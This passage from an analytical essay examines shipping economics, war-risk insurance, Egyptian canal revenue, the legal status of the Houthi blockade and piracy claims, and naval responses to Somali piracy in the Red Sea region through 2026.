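| $50 million, $60,000 a day | $720,000 | $400,000 | 0.64% |
| $100 million tanker, $500,000 a day | $6 million | $400,000 | 5.6% |

The premium rises with the ship's value but the length of the detour doesn't, so cheaper ships should be the last to leave a dangerous lane. Traffic in 2024 showed some sign of this. In the week ending 16 June, the average size of ships in the Bab el-Mandeb was the lowest since at least the end of 2022, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence. Smaller ships are usually worth less, though size is only a rough guide to value.

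The detour is much longer for a tanker carrying Saudi oil to Asia. Lin and Azhar (2026), writing for S&P Global, cite an estimate by Niels Rasmussen of BIMCO that without the Bab el-Mandeb, the voyage from the Saudi Red Sea coast would be more than twice as long to China and five to six times as long to India. If the direct voyage to India takes a week, a voyage five times as long adds four weeks. At $500,000 a day, those four weeks cost $14 million, or 14 percent of the value of a $100 million tanker, plus the Suez Canal toll. On cost alone, the exporter should pay a 7 percent premium and send the ship south through the strait.

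### The most that anyone can charge for passage

Let *D* be the extra cost of the detour, *T* the canal toll and *P* the war-risk premium. Let *R* be the amount the owner would pay to avoid the danger that remains despite insurance, including harm to the crew. The owner uses the shorter route as long as *T* + *P* + *R* is less than *D*. If someone demands a further fee, the owner will pay at most *D* − *T* − *P* − *R*.

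In the first example, with a 0.2 percent premium and *R* at zero, an attacker can charge at most $120,000. If he makes the lane more dangerous, *P* and *R* rise and he can charge less. He can charge more, up to $320,000, only if owners and insurers believe that payment removes the danger.

Egypt faces the same limit, although it charges ships lawfully. In June 2026 the Suez Canal Authority announced higher surcharges, including its first ever on container ships, according to The Middle East Observer's *Suez Canal Targets $10bn Revenue as Traffic Rebounds 23.6%* (2026). Tolls and insurance premiums both reduce what a shipowner saves by using the canal, so every extra $100,000 in tolls lowers the premium at which a $100 million ship should go around Africa by 0.1 percentage points.

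When a route becomes dangerous, buyers can also switch to a different seller. Al-Monitor's *Tankers keep sailing Red Sea despite Houthi threats* (2026) cites the data firm Kpler, which found that the attacks near the strait were encouraging Asian buyers to take oil from the Atlantic instead. If an Indian refinery can buy similar oil elsewhere for a little more, it doesn't matter to the refinery how far a Saudi tanker would have to sail. The Houthis therefore have less leverage over Saudi Arabia than one would expect from the length of the detour, though Saudi Arabia still loses the sale.

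The limit also rises when many ships go around at once. Longer voyages tie up ships, which raises the cost of hiring one and so the cost of each extra day at sea. Rasmussen estimates that a full return to Suez would reduce demand for container ships by about 10 percent, and for other types by 2 to 3 percent. Because the detour gets more expensive as more owners choose it, some ships will probably keep using Suez even during a mass diversion.

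### Do insurers close shipping lanes?

*The Underwriter's War* (Alkudsi, 2026) quotes a London broker's remark that "a navy closes a strait for days; an underwriter closes it for months". The remark was made over coffee and is weak evidence, but there is a serious argument behind it. Ships often cannot legally or contractually enter dangerous waters without war-risk cover (Schuler, 2026, *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages*), so a few decisions in the insurance market can affect a very large number of ships.

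Something similar happened at the start of the Iran war, when reinsurers, which insure other insurers, withdrew from part of the market. Mutual clubs together insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against liabilities, and on 1 March 2026 several of them gave 72 hours' notice that they were cancelling certain war policies for the Gulf. Owners who wanted to keep sailing there had to negotiate cover for each voyage. About two weeks later, a quote for passage through Hormuz was about 5 percent of the ship's value, roughly five times the level in the first days of the war, according to Claims Journal (2026).

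Insurers deny that they stopped the traffic. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed the main war underwriters in the first week of the conflict, and 88 percent of those who answered were still willing to insure hulls. The association blamed the standstill on the danger to crews and ships. Patrick Tiernan, the head of Lloyd's, says in Bloomberg's *Lloyd's CEO Says It's Critical Mideast War Cover Stays Available* (2026) that owners rarely asked for cover to send tankers through Hormuz, because they were concentrating on safety.

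These people have an obvious interest in the answer. The survey asked about willingness, and an insurer can be willing to offer cover at a price nobody will pay. The Maritime Executive's *Lloyd's Stands Ready to Work With U.S. on Insurance for Hormuz Transits* (2026) reported that some underwriters and reinsurers backed out. Tiernan's point is harder to dismiss. If price were the main obstacle, insurers should have received many enquiries but sold few policies, although owners who had already heard the price may not have bothered to ask.

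The association cited a Lloyd's List Intelligence count of 111 transits through Hormuz in about three weeks, and said over 60 percent of the traffic had a link to Iran or had negotiated Iran's consent. Those ships had less to fear, but many of them were also sanctioned tankers that didn't depend on London for insurance. Their passage therefore doesn't show whether danger or insurance kept other ships away.

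The Red Sea allows better tests, because premiums and traffic there have sometimes moved in different directions. These are weekly averages for large cargo ships in the Bab el-Mandeb, worked out from monthly or four-week totals where necessary:

| Period | Transits a week | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | More than 500 | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
| 20 May to 16 June 2024 | 215 | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
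| April to September 2025 | 226 | Kuehne+Nagel |
| November 2025 | 263 | Lloyd's List |
| Six months before the Saudi embargo | 296 | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
| 13 to 19 July 2026 | 354 | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
| 20 to 26 July 2026 | 269 | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
| 17 to 23 August 2026 | 302 | Lloyd's List Intelligence |

(Lloyd's List Intelligence dates the article behind the first two rows to May 2026, but it describes the sinking of the *Tutor* in June 2024.)

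By early January 2026 the Houthis had not attacked a ship for 100 days and insurance was cheap, but traffic through the Suez Canal was still 60 percent below its level in the same week of 2023. The owner in the first example would have saved money by using the canal at that point, so the premium alone can't have kept so many ships away. gCaptain nevertheless called insurance costs a major reason for the container lines' delay. That may be right for expensive ships, since the break-even premium in the table above is only 0.16 percent for a ship worth $200 million.

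A low premium didn't reassure the shipping lines much. Simon Heaney of the consultancy Drewry, whom Kuehne+Nagel quoted after the ceasefire, thought carriers would have to be "utterly convinced" that the Red Sea was safe before returning. He also called premiums a good barometer of whether they would. Shipowners watch premiums and can infer from a fall that people with money at stake expect fewer attacks, but the fall doesn't itself cause ships to return.

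The opposite happened in July 2026. Premiums for the southern Red Sea rose above 1 percent, three times the break-even level in the first example, and traffic fell by 24 percent in a week, from 354 transits to 269. But container lines kept sailing, and Lloyd's List Intelligence found that they were still planning to send more ships. Transits by tankers outside the shadow fleet fell from 91 to 53, which accounts for 38 of the 85 transits lost. However, the week before the embargo had been unusually busy. Compared with the average of the preceding weeks, these tankers account for about 33 of the 46 transits lost, or roughly 70 percent.

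Every ship in the southern Red Sea faced a higher premium that week, but the owners the Houthis had named were much more likely to leave. This suggests that owners respond to the danger itself. The comparison is imperfect because container lines may have paid much less than the quoted rates, and tanker owners with Saudi business faced the highest premiums.

The effects of insurance prices and danger are easier to tell apart in one shipping company's choices. Pankaj Khanna, head of the shipping group Heidmar, told Reuters in September that its tankers were avoiding Saudi ports on the Red Sea but still going through Hormuz. Insurers were charging 6 to 9 percent at Hormuz, at least twice the rate at Yanbu. He said this was because the United States was giving ships some protection at Hormuz, while nobody was protecting Saudi trade in the Red Sea. An owner who followed premiums would have done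 the reverse, unless the Hormuz voyages paid much better. This is only one company, but its choice is hard to explain if insurers are deciding where ships go.

Insurers matter more where they refuse cover. In August, after reinsurers withdrew support for some war-risk products, the liability clubs sold replacement cover. The version for charterers appears to have excluded all Saudi-owned, Saudi-operated and Saudi-flagged ships but covered others, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence. Saudi officials responded by seeking state-backed insurance. Lloyd's List Intelligence reported that their early talks with the insurer MS Amlin were inconclusive. By late September, the cabinet had put the Saudi Reinsurance Company in charge of a national war-risk pool.

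So insurers probably do help empty a lane, but as a secondary cause. They can charge owners for a threat the same day it appears, and a 72-hour notice makes many owners reconsider at once. But insurance also keeps some ships in the lane, because few owners could bear the loss of a $100 million tanker, while many can pay an insurer $300,000 to take on that risk. Without insurance, the Houthis might have frightened away more ships with the same attacks.

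### Why container ships, bulk carriers and tankers reacted differently

In late 2025 tankers had largely returned to the Red Sea, while container lines were the most reluctant to use it. By August 2026 container lines were coming back and tankers were leaving. BIMCO's figures for the last quarter of 2025, which Maritime Professional published, show how much use of the Red Sea differed by ship type at the end of the first campaign.

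| Ship type | Suez transits in late 2025, compared with 2023 | After the Saudi embargo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container ships | −86% | Lines kept restoring services |
| Bulk carriers | −55% | Within the normal range |
| Crude oil tankers | −32% | Mainstream traffic in the strait 38% below normal |
| Tankers for refined products | −19% | Part of the late-August recovery in the strait |

A container line's ships call at a fixed series of ports on dates that customers plan around, so rerouting one service means reorganizing many ships and port calls. Schuler reported that Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd are spreading their latest three returns to Suez over six weeks, until 14 January 2027. Switching back would disrupt the timetable a second time. It therefore makes sense for a line to wait until it expects a long calm before returning, and then to keep using the route despite a bad week.

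This explains much of the lines' behaviour in the summer of 2026. *Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd Expand Red Sea Return With New Jeddah Call* (Schuler, 2026) reported on 10 August, three weeks into the embargo, that Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd were adding a Saudi port to one of their services. A day later, *Three Killed in Attack on Ship in Red Sea* (Ghobari, Saul and Abdallah, 2026) cited sources who said a missile had hit a container ship. In September the two lines moved four more services to the Suez Canal, and the Chinese carrier COSCO sent a ship south through it for the first time since the crisis began, according to gCaptain's *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (2026).

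The lines do respond to some risks. When the Iran war began, they halted or even reversed their return because they feared for their schedules, according to Lin and Azhar. In late October, two of the ten largest carriers, Evergreen and ZIM, were still staying away, according to Ship & Bunker. ZIM is Israeli, so the Houthis' old threats apply to it directly.

Container lines also had less reason to hurry back to the canal than the cost of the detour suggests. Long voyages absorb ships that would otherwise compete for cargo, which keeps freight rates up. Hapag-Lloyd earned $999 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $172 million a year earlier, while carrying about the same number of containers, according to gCaptain's *Hapag-Lloyd Profit Surges as Freight Rates Rise, Red Sea Services Return* (2026). Strong demand and congested ports also contributed to the increase. The lines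 would do best as a group if none of them returned, but any one of them saves money by using the canal while its competitors take the detour, which is probably why they didn't stay away for long.

Tanker owners decide cargo by cargo and go where the pay is good. Product tankers used the Suez Canal 45 percent less in 2024 than in 2023, but the gap narrowed as freight rates for the voyage improved. Then Iran disrupted Hormuz, and Saudi Arabia sent its oil to Yanbu, on the Red Sea, instead. Crude exports from Yanbu rose from 816,000 barrels a day in February 2026 to nearly four million in April. Tankers returned to the Bab el-Mandeb strait in larger numbers than at any time in more than two years, even though the region had become more dangerous, and in July the Houthis threatened this trade.

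The largest tankers, called VLCCs, carry about two million barrels each and are too deep for the Suez Canal when full. They handled nearly 85 percent of crude loadings in the region, so an owner who wanted to avoid the Houthis couldn't simply send a full ship north. To get through the canal, some VLCCs began to load less oil at Yanbu or unload part of it at Ain Sukhna, on Egypt's Red Sea coast. They then filled up again at Sidi Kerir on the Mediterranean, where the Sumed pipeline delivers oil from Ain Sukhna. VLCC traffic through the canal quadrupled. Saudi Arabia's customers got their oil later and paid more for it, while the owners of crude tankers had their best market in two decades.

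Bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as grain and ore, also sail from one contract to the next, and their numbers in the strait vary more from week to week than those of other ships. They depend less on trade between Asia and Europe. Neither the first campaign nor the embargo had a very distinctive effect on them. In late September, dry cargo was still moving through the strait, while only a handful of tankers used it each day.

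### What Egypt lost

Ships that go around Africa pay no canal tolls, so Egypt has lost revenue because of a dispute to which it isn't a party. Its prime minister put the loss at more than $6 billion a year, according to *Suez Canal Revenue Still Far Below Peak, Egypt Says* (Ncube, 2026). In September 2026 another minister estimated the net loss at nearly $11 billion, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because a loss of $6 billion a year since the start of 2024 would have reached about $16 billion by then. The yearly figure may apply only to the worst of the crisis, or the net figure may account for something that the yearly one leaves out.

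Suez Canal revenue has been recovering. It rose 23 percent to $4.67 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Hartley (2026), in *Suez Canal Revenue Rises 23 Percent in the 2025/2026 Fiscal Year*. allAfrica's *Egypt Declares Suez Canal Secure As August Revenue Surges to $567 Million* (2026) reports $567 million for August, up from $326 million in August 2025. The article gives the increase as 56.7 percent, but on these figures it is 74 percent.

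Part of the Suez Canal's recovery came from the Houthis' own embargo. The canal's July revenue was 42 percent higher than a year earlier, and gCaptain's *Suez Canal Revival Gathers Pace as Hormuz Crisis Reroutes Ships* (2026) attributes this both to the trouble at Hormuz and to Houthi threats in the southern Red Sea. The Houthis had frightened ships away from the canal in 2024, but in 2026 tankers carrying Saudi oil went north through it to avoid them and paid tolls to Egypt.

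## Permits, fees and blockades declared without legal authority

Egypt can charge ships for using the Suez Canal because it is a recognized state and the canal runs through its land. Recognition means that other states accept a government as lawful and grant it the legal rights of one. Hardly any state recognizes the Houthis, although Iran accepted a Houthi appointee as Yemen's ambassador in 2019. The Houthis have declared a blockade anyway, and run an office that sends rules to shipping companies. In 2024 anonymous sources told a UN panel of experts that the Houthis were collecting about $180 million a month in safe-passage fees, but that figure is almost certainly far too high.

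### What recognition provides

A group that controls territory can raise a lot of money without recognition. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) lists taxes as the Houthis' main source of revenue, along with customs duties. The Houthis also run most of Yemen's telephone infrastructure, and phone companies in the region pay an estimated $20 million a month for international calls because nobody else can connect a call to Sanaa.

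Recognition matters more when money has to cross a border. The Houthis used to collect fees from airlines that flew over Yemen, which is probably the closest they have come to a regular toll on passing traffic. This income stopped in April 2025. The panel thinks it probably stopped because the United States had designated the Houthis a foreign terrorist organization. The designation also affected payments through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers, and several banks planned to move from Sanaa to Aden, in government territory.

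Yemen's recognized government has the legal right to export the country's oil, but Houthi attacks on terminals and tankers in late 2022 largely stopped exports from the government's territory, according to Algohbary's *Blockade for Blockade*.

Even a recognized Houthi government could not lawfully charge ships for sailing through the Bab el-Mandeb. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may charge a passing ship for a specific service, such as piloting, but not for the passage itself. The same objection applies to Iran, a recognized state, if it charges for passage under the transit rules it has imposed at Hormuz.

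### Are the Houthis pirates?

Saudi Arabia's military spokesman, Turki al-Maliki, described Houthi threats to ships as "acts of maritime piracy", according to PBS's *A new threat by Yemen's Houthis could widen the Iran war*. Saudi diplomats repeated the accusation at the UN Security Council on 23 July 2026, according to Arab News' *Houthi ‘blockade’ claims fabricated and ship attacks are ‘piracy’* (2026).

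The convention defines piracy more narrowly than everyday speech does, as illegal violence, detention or robbery that the people on a private ship or aircraft commit for private ends, against another ship, outside any state's territorial waters. Somali gangs usually meet this definition, because they attack from their own boats, far out at sea, for money. The same attack within 12 nautical miles of the coast is legally armed robbery, which the coastal state has to deal with. The difference matters because any state's warships may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, and that state's courts may try the crew.

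Most Houthi attacks don't meet the legal definition of piracy. Missiles launched from land don't come from a ship, and the narrowest part of the strait lies entirely within territorial waters, where an attack doesn't count as piracy. The capture of the *Galaxy Leader* comes closer, since armed men landed on it from a helicopter in the open Red Sea. Whether that was piracy depends on the meaning of "private ends" in the definition. A group with a political cause is not a pirate if the phrase means personal gain. But if it covers anything done without a state's authority, the Houthis may well be pirates, because few states accept that they have that authority. A US appeals court took the broader view in 2013, in a case about activists who attacked Japanese whaling ships. Lawyers still disagree, but the answer affects only the few attacks that meet the rest of the definition.

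### Blockade for blockade

The Houthis describe themselves as a government at war. Their spokesman called the July embargo "blockade for blockade", a response to a Saudi "siege for nearly 12 years", according to Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthis announce maritime ban on Saudi shipping amid rising tensions* (2026). (The Saudi-led coalition intervened in 2015, a little over 11 years earlier.) Mohammed al-Bukhaiti, a senior Houthi politician who was on the Iranian plane that could not land in Sanaa, told Algohbary that the dispute was about "Yemen's sovereign right to manage flights to and from its territory". Yemen's recognized government said it had bombed the runway because the plane had no authorization. Both sides agree that Yemen may decide who lands there, and each claims to be its legitimate government.

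Saudi Arabia denies that there is a siege. Al-Maliki said that more than 300 commercial ships had entered the Houthi-held ports in the first half of 2026, or about 50 a month. Khabar Agency's *UN Report Refutes Houthi Claims of Four-Month Ship Detentions in Yemen* (2026), from a Yemeni outlet hostile to the Houthis, reported that UN inspectors also contradicted the claim that ships with food and medicine waited up to four months. These figures rule out a complete closure, but they don't settle the complaint about inspections and delays, which Algohbary reports that many Yemenis share. The Houthis have a stronger case about the airport than about the ports.

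Even if the Houthis are right about the siege, they would need a legal basis for a blockade of their own. A blockade is an act of war that stops ships of all nations from reaching or leaving an enemy's coast. Traditionally, only states could impose one, or rebels whom other states had accepted as belligerents. Britain gave the Confederacy that status in 1861, during the American Civil War, without recognizing it as a state. Governments have rarely granted it since.

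The conditions for a lawful blockade come mostly from custom, which experts wrote down in the San Remo Manual in 1994. The Houthi embargo would not have met several of these conditions even if a state had declared it.

| Condition | The Houthi embargo on Saudi Arabia |
| --- | --- |
| The blockading side announces the start, duration and area, and gives neutral ships time to leave | Start at 12:01 GMT on 20 July 2026, with no defined area and no time to leave |
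| Its forces make the blockade effective | Container ships kept calling at Jeddah, and tankers at Yanbu |
| It treats ships of all nations alike | All ships calling at Saudi ports in July, but only Saudi companies by September |
| It captures ships, and attacks only those that resist after a warning | Missiles and drones fired from a distance, after a general warning |

The Houthis are a party to an armed conflict, so the laws of war bind them and forbid attacks on civilian ships, but that status doesn't give them a state's rights at sea. They are therefore mostly neither pirates nor lawful blockaders. The coalition has a stronger legal position because it acts in support of Yemen's recognized government, which can close its own ports, but this doesn't entitle the coalition to starve the people who depend on those ports.

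The Security Council has consistently sided with Yemen's recognized government. It imposed an asset freeze and a travel ban in Resolution 2140 (2014) and an arms embargo on the Houthis in Resolution 2216 (2015). Saudi Arabia bases much of its case on Resolution 2216. In January 2024, the Council condemned the attacks on shipping in Resolution 2722 and took note of states' right to defend their vessels. In November 2026 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2837, which renews the sanctions for a year and demands that the attacks stop, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026). Somalia's case was simpler because its transitional government wanted help and consented to Resolution 1816 (2008), which allowed foreign navies to chase pirates into Somali waters.

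### The permit office

The Houthis set up the Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center (HOCC) in February 2024, three months after they captured the *Galaxy Leader*. It tells shipping companies which voyages the Houthis forbid, though its stated purpose is to reduce the war's harm to civilians. Ahmed Hamed, who runs it, also controls the body that oversees humanitarian aid in Houthi territory, and a Yemeni think tank has accused him of diverting public funds, according to DW's *Are Houthis blackmailing shipping companies for millions?* (2024).

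The HOCC's emails are worded like a regulator's letters. MarineLink's *Houthis Threaten Targeted Attacks on Shipping Companies Visiting Saudi Ports* (2026) reported that the office's July 2026 warning against calling at Saudi ports recommended "due diligence and the utmost care" and threatened violators with "sanctions" as well as attack. The office had already copied the American practice of publishing names in September 2025, when it announced sanctions on 13 companies (including ExxonMobil and Chevron), nine executives and two ships.

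American sanctions work without violence because banks worldwide refuse to handle the money of anyone on the US sanctions list. No bank outside Houthi territory does this for the HOCC, so it has to rely on the threat of missile attacks to enforce its sanctions.

A company whose ships are not banned can also ask the HOCC to confirm a safe transit. The office told TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, that this service is optional and free. Industry bodies have advised companies not to answer its messages. Some ships came under attack within days of hearing from the HOCC, and Mohammed al-Basha, the risk adviser, suspects that the office has used the correspondence to build a "target base".

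The official style probably still helps the Houthis. Shipping companies already have staff who check cargoes and customers against government lists, and they can check a Houthi list too without writing to Sanaa. Owners can also learn from written rules what to do to be left alone, which they couldn't learn from missile attacks alone. A source at one company that received the July email took it less seriously, as "a reminder of their presence in the area".

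Ships did not consistently obey Houthi warnings in 2025. On 24 May the Houthis radioed the *Dark Ocean*, a small container ship, and warned it not to enter the port of Aden. It went to Djibouti instead. A month later they gave a similar warning to the *Kota Naluri*, which ignored it and unloaded as planned. The UN panel verified recordings of both conversations. Nine days before their order of 29 November 2026, the Houthis had also told ships to leave Saudi Red Sea ports and airlines to avoid Saudi airspace, according to gCaptain's *Houthis Order Ships to Leave Saudi Red Sea Ports After Hodeidah Airstrikes* (2026). Their need to repeat the order suggests that the first one had not worked.

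### The claim of $180 million a month

The UN experts' 2024 report contains one paragraph on safe-passage fees. Their sources alleged that "a few shipping agencies" paid the Houthis not to attack their ships. The agencies supposedly arranged this with a company linked to a senior Houthi leader and paid into accounts in several countries, partly through hawala, an informal system in which brokers settle debts among themselves without sending cash. The sources estimated that the Houthis earned about $180 million a month from the fees. The experts wrote that they had not been able to verify any of this.

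The draft already included this warning, so the experts didn't add it for the final version. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis On Track to Earn $2B a Year*, published on 4 November 2024, described the unreleased draft and mentioned that the panel could not verify the figure. Some later coverage suggested that the draft lacked the warning. *Houthis Threaten Shipping, But Blackmail Earns Them Little* (2024), published by the same outlet on 29 November, contrasts analysts' reading of the draft with the caution in the final version. Many readers simply remembered the figure without the warning.

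The source of the number is less clear. In the earlier article, The Maritime Executive referred to the panel's conversations with local shipbrokers, but in the later one it thought the main source was an anonymous Yemeni website hostile to the Houthis. DW traced a similar claim to Sheba Intelligence, a Yemeni group that wrote in February 2024 that ships were paying $500,000 to $1 million each. The group offered no evidence and did not answer DW's questions. If the panel's sources had all read the same website, their agreement is very weak evidence for the number.

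The HOCC told TradeWinds that the claims were "fabricated, with no basis in reality". It would deny them even if they were true, since payments would embarrass both sides. Several shipping sources told the newspaper that payments had been made. The Houthis know how to run such a scheme, because they already charge phone companies, gas distributors and hauliers on land for protection. But Stephen Askins, a London lawyer who specializes in piracy, had heard only one rumour of cash payments at sea, and nobody who wrote to the Houthis had mentioned a price to him.

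It is easier to check the amount than to check whether anyone paid. About 950 large cargo ships a month used the strait in 2024. The table shows the fee each payer would have owed for the total to reach $180 million.

| Share of ships that pay | Payers a month | Fee per transit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 950 | $189,000 |
| Half | 475 | $379,000 |
| A quarter | 238 | $758,000 |
| One in ten | 95 | $1.9 million |

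The owners of many of these ships had little reason to pay. The Houthis had generally left alone ships that served Russian and Chinese interests, and most owners still using the route believed they were safe. Askins told DW that, apart from these owners, paying might be worthwhile for only "a handful".

The fees also look too high for the danger. By the high estimate used earlier to judge insurance premiums, the expected damage to a $100 million ship on one transit in 2024 was $130,000, less than the fee in the first row. The owner might pay more than the expected damage to protect the crew, but by the earlier comparison of routes should pay at most $320,000, and only if the payment also made war-risk insurance unnecessary. At that price, 59 percent of all the ships in the strait would have had to pay. A scheme involving hundreds of ships a month could hardly have stayed a rumour. Owners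 of ships with a much more expensive detour could pay more, but the container lines with the largest ships had mostly left.

Comparisons with other income point the same way. At $180 million a month, the Houthis would have passed the Somali pirates' total ransoms for 2005 to 2012 in less than three months. They would also have been earning more than half as much as the Suez Canal, which took in $337.8 million in May 2024, according to DW. (DW gives the drop from $648 million a year earlier as 64.3 percent, but it is 48 percent.)

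The panel's 2025 report doesn't include ship fees in its account of how the Houthis raise money, although it describes charges on gravel, phone calls and excess baggage. The experts did write that the Houthis kept using the same avenues as before, and they referred to a long passage of the 2024 report that includes the paragraph on fees, so the omission isn't quite a retraction. But if ship fees had really become the Houthis' largest source of income in 2024, the 2025 report would surely have mentioned them specifically. Some owners or agents may have paid, but the total was probably a small fraction of $180 million.

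The idea of charging fees came back in July 2026, when Reuters reported on the 29th that the Houthis were considering them for the southern Red Sea. A minister in Yemen's recognized government said that Iranian advisers were "directly involved" in designing the scheme, according to CNA's *Yemen government accuses Houthis of planning fees for Red Sea transit* (2026). Three days later the HOCC denied any such plan and said that passage remained free, according to Al-Monitor's *Yemen's Houthis deny plans to impose fees on ships sailing through* (2026).

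### What piracy cost everyone else

In principle, a regular toll would be better for both sides than attacks. *The Welfare Cost of Lawlessness* (2015), a study of Somali piracy by the economists Timothy Besley, Thiemo Fetzer and Hannes Mueller, estimates the size of the gain.

The economists used about 24,000 contracts for ships carrying dry bulk cargo such as grain and ore. Each contract gives a price and a route, so they could compare how prices changed on routes through the waters where pirates hunted and on other routes when attacks surged in 2008. A worldwide rise in fuel prices or in demand for ships should have affected both. The monsoon provided a further check because it keeps pirates' boats ashore. If piracy caused the price difference, the difference should shrink in the monsoon months and return afterwards.

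"The Welfare Cost of Lawlessness: Evidence from Somali Piracy" found that piracy raised shipping costs on the exposed routes by 8 to 12 percent. From this, the paper calculated that the pirates' income of about $120 million cost other people more than $630 million. Shipowners paid for guards, insurance and faster sailing, and none of that money went to the pirates.

The 2012 draft of the study estimated the cost to others at more than $1.5 billion. Its estimate of the effect on prices was about 8 percent, so that effect didn't fall between the versions. The reduction in cost must therefore come mainly from how the economists extended the price effect from their contracts to a larger volume of trade and worked out how much of the extra spending was waste. That step involves more guesswork than the comparison of routes, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact ratio of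 harm to income. The ratio fell from more than 12 to about five, which still makes piracy a very wasteful way to move money from shipowners to Somalis.

If 20,000 ships a year had split the $120 million, each would have paid $6,000. The $630 million loss, split the same way, comes to $31,500 per ship. If owners had trusted the pirates to leave paying ships alone, they could have offered twice what the pirates were earning and still saved more than half of their own costs.

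### Why no stable toll emerged

Shipowners could not buy safe passage off Somalia because dozens of gangs worked the same waters, and paying one would not have stopped the others from attacking. Several groups collecting tolls can also drive ships away by charging too much in total. If an owner will pay at most $320,000 before going around Africa, one group could charge $300,000 and keep the traffic. If a second group further along the route asks for another $100,000, the ship takes the detour and neither group gets anything. Each group would gain if the other charged less, but neither has a reason to lower its own fee first.

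The Houthis are better placed, since one organization controls their coast, but a ship that paid them could still meet Somali pirates in the Gulf of Aden. The Houthis also may not be the only people asking for money in their name. In its denial of August 2026, the HOCC told companies not to pay "unauthorized individuals or entities", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yemen's Houthis say no plans to tax vessels in Red Sea*. This may have been a routine warning about fraud, but an owner would still have to wonder whether the person collecting the fee could prevent a missile attack.

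A safe-passage fee is also harder to trust than a ransom. An owner who pays a ransom gets the ship back within days and knows that the money worked. After paying for safe passage, the owner usually sees no attack, but most ships that don't pay aren't attacked either. If a missile does hit a ship that has paid, the owner can't tell whether the Houthis cheated or used an old ownership record, and no court will order a refund. Paying might also lead to a larger demand, since it shows that the company has money and is afraid.

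American sanctions make paying the Houthis riskier. The United States listed the group as terrorists in early 2024 and added the stricter designation of foreign terrorist organization in March 2025. That designation can make it a crime to knowingly give the Houthis money, even for foreigners with few ties to the United States. The Maritime Executive pointed out that a shipowner who pays through hawala risks heavy penalties from the US Treasury and the European Union. The UN panel considers the asset freeze to cover the Houthis as a whole. Askins told TradeWinds that companies, by contrast, paid Somali ransoms legally and with insurers' support when the yearly total was close to $180 million.

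The sanctions hinder Houthi fees more by forcing payments into secrecy than by threatening fines. Somali pirates became known for releasing ships because lawyers and insurers handled many of the payments and remembered what happened afterward. If every payment to the Houthis has to stay hidden, they can't publish a price, and shipowners can't learn whether earlier payers passed safely. The sanctions probably didn't stop every payment, but they made it very hard for a market in safe passage to form.

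Shipowners in these waters have bought protection from sellers who were not the attackers. In the early 2010s, companies with ties to Yemeni military and security officials hired out Yemen's warships and sailors as escorts against Somali pirates for up to $55,000 a trip, according to al-Basha. The officials had a recognized state's navy and could take payment openly, and shipowners could see the escort they had paid for.

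The Houthis also have political reasons not to charge ships for passage. A fee on every ship would give every trading nation a grievance against them, whereas the embargo is aimed at Saudi Arabia. Charging would also strengthen the Saudi argument that they are pirates, because a group that sells safe passage can less easily claim that it isn't acting for private ends.

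## Naval and military responses and their results

Shipowners who can't buy safe passage from an attacker depend on navies or on guards they hire themselves. Governments responded to the Somali pirates and the Houthis by shielding ships at sea, attacking the coast the attackers operated from, and making deals with the attackers. Off Somalia, governments mostly shielded ships, and hijackings had almost stopped by 2013. The United States tried all three responses against the Houthis between December 2023 and May 2025, and two months later the Houthis sank the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*.

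### Patrols, a corridor and armed guards off Somalia

The EU's Operation Atalanta began in December 2008, and one of its first jobs was to escort World Food Programme ships like the one Afweyne's men had captured in 2005. A US-led force followed in January 2009 and a NATO operation, Ocean Shield, that August. China, India, Japan and Russia also sent warships. Together they could not watch the whole area, which was about as big as western Europe. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee reported in 2012 that a one-hour response time would require more than 80 warships with helicopters, several times the number on patrol.

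The navies therefore concentrated on the Gulf of Aden. In early 2009 they marked out a transit corridor there, nearly 500 nautical miles long, with a lane in each direction. Warships patrolled the corridor, and merchant ships of similar speed went through in groups.

A corridor works because pirates need time to reach and board a ship. A skiff doing 25 knots gains 11 nautical miles an hour on a ship doing 14. If the lookout spots the skiff five miles away, the pirates need about 27 minutes to catch up, and in that time a helicopter can fly roughly 50 miles. Five warships spaced 100 miles apart could in theory protect the whole corridor if their helicopters were already in the air.

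Shipping associations also published protective measures called Best Management Practices, which advised captains to report their position to UKMTO, post extra lookouts, put razor wire around the deck, sail fast and prepare a citadel. According to the 2011 edition, pirates had never managed to board a ship sailing at more than 18 knots. Most of these measures only gained a few minutes, but that could be enough time for a helicopter to arrive.

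Armed guards could respond to an attack without waiting for help. A team of about four could fire warning shots while the pirates were still hundreds of metres away, and pirates are not known to have hijacked any ship with armed guards on board during these years. Many flag states were reluctant to allow weapons on merchant ships. The UN's shipping agency issued guidance on hiring guards only in May 2011, and Britain announced that October that it would allow them. Estimates of the share of ships carrying guards in 2012 range from about a quarter to more than half. Using armed guards also put innocent people at risk. In February 2012, Italian marines protecting the tanker *Enrica Lexie* shot dead two Indian fishermen, apparently mistaking them for pirates.

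Navies captured many suspects but at first had nowhere to try them. In January 2011 Jack Lang, who advised the UN on piracy, estimated that more than nine in ten went free. Kenya, the Seychelles and other countries later held trials, and by 2013 about 20 countries had prosecuted or were holding more than 1,000 suspects. Belgian police caught Afweyne in October 2013 by inviting him to advise on a film about his life. Still, Shortland estimated a 5 percent chance of death or prison, which suggests that the courts alone would not have deterred many young men.

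Foreign forces rarely attacked the pirates' bases. In May 2012, EU helicopters destroyed boats and fuel on a beach near Xarardheere, and the EU never announced another such raid.

Most of the money spent against Somali piracy went into protecting ships. Oceans Beyond Piracy, an American research project, estimated that naval operations cost about $1.3 billion in 2011, or around $65,000 for each of 20,000 passing ships. The pirates collected at least $151 million in ransoms that year, and governments spent more than eight times that amount on naval operations.

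### Two stages of decline, 2008 to 2013

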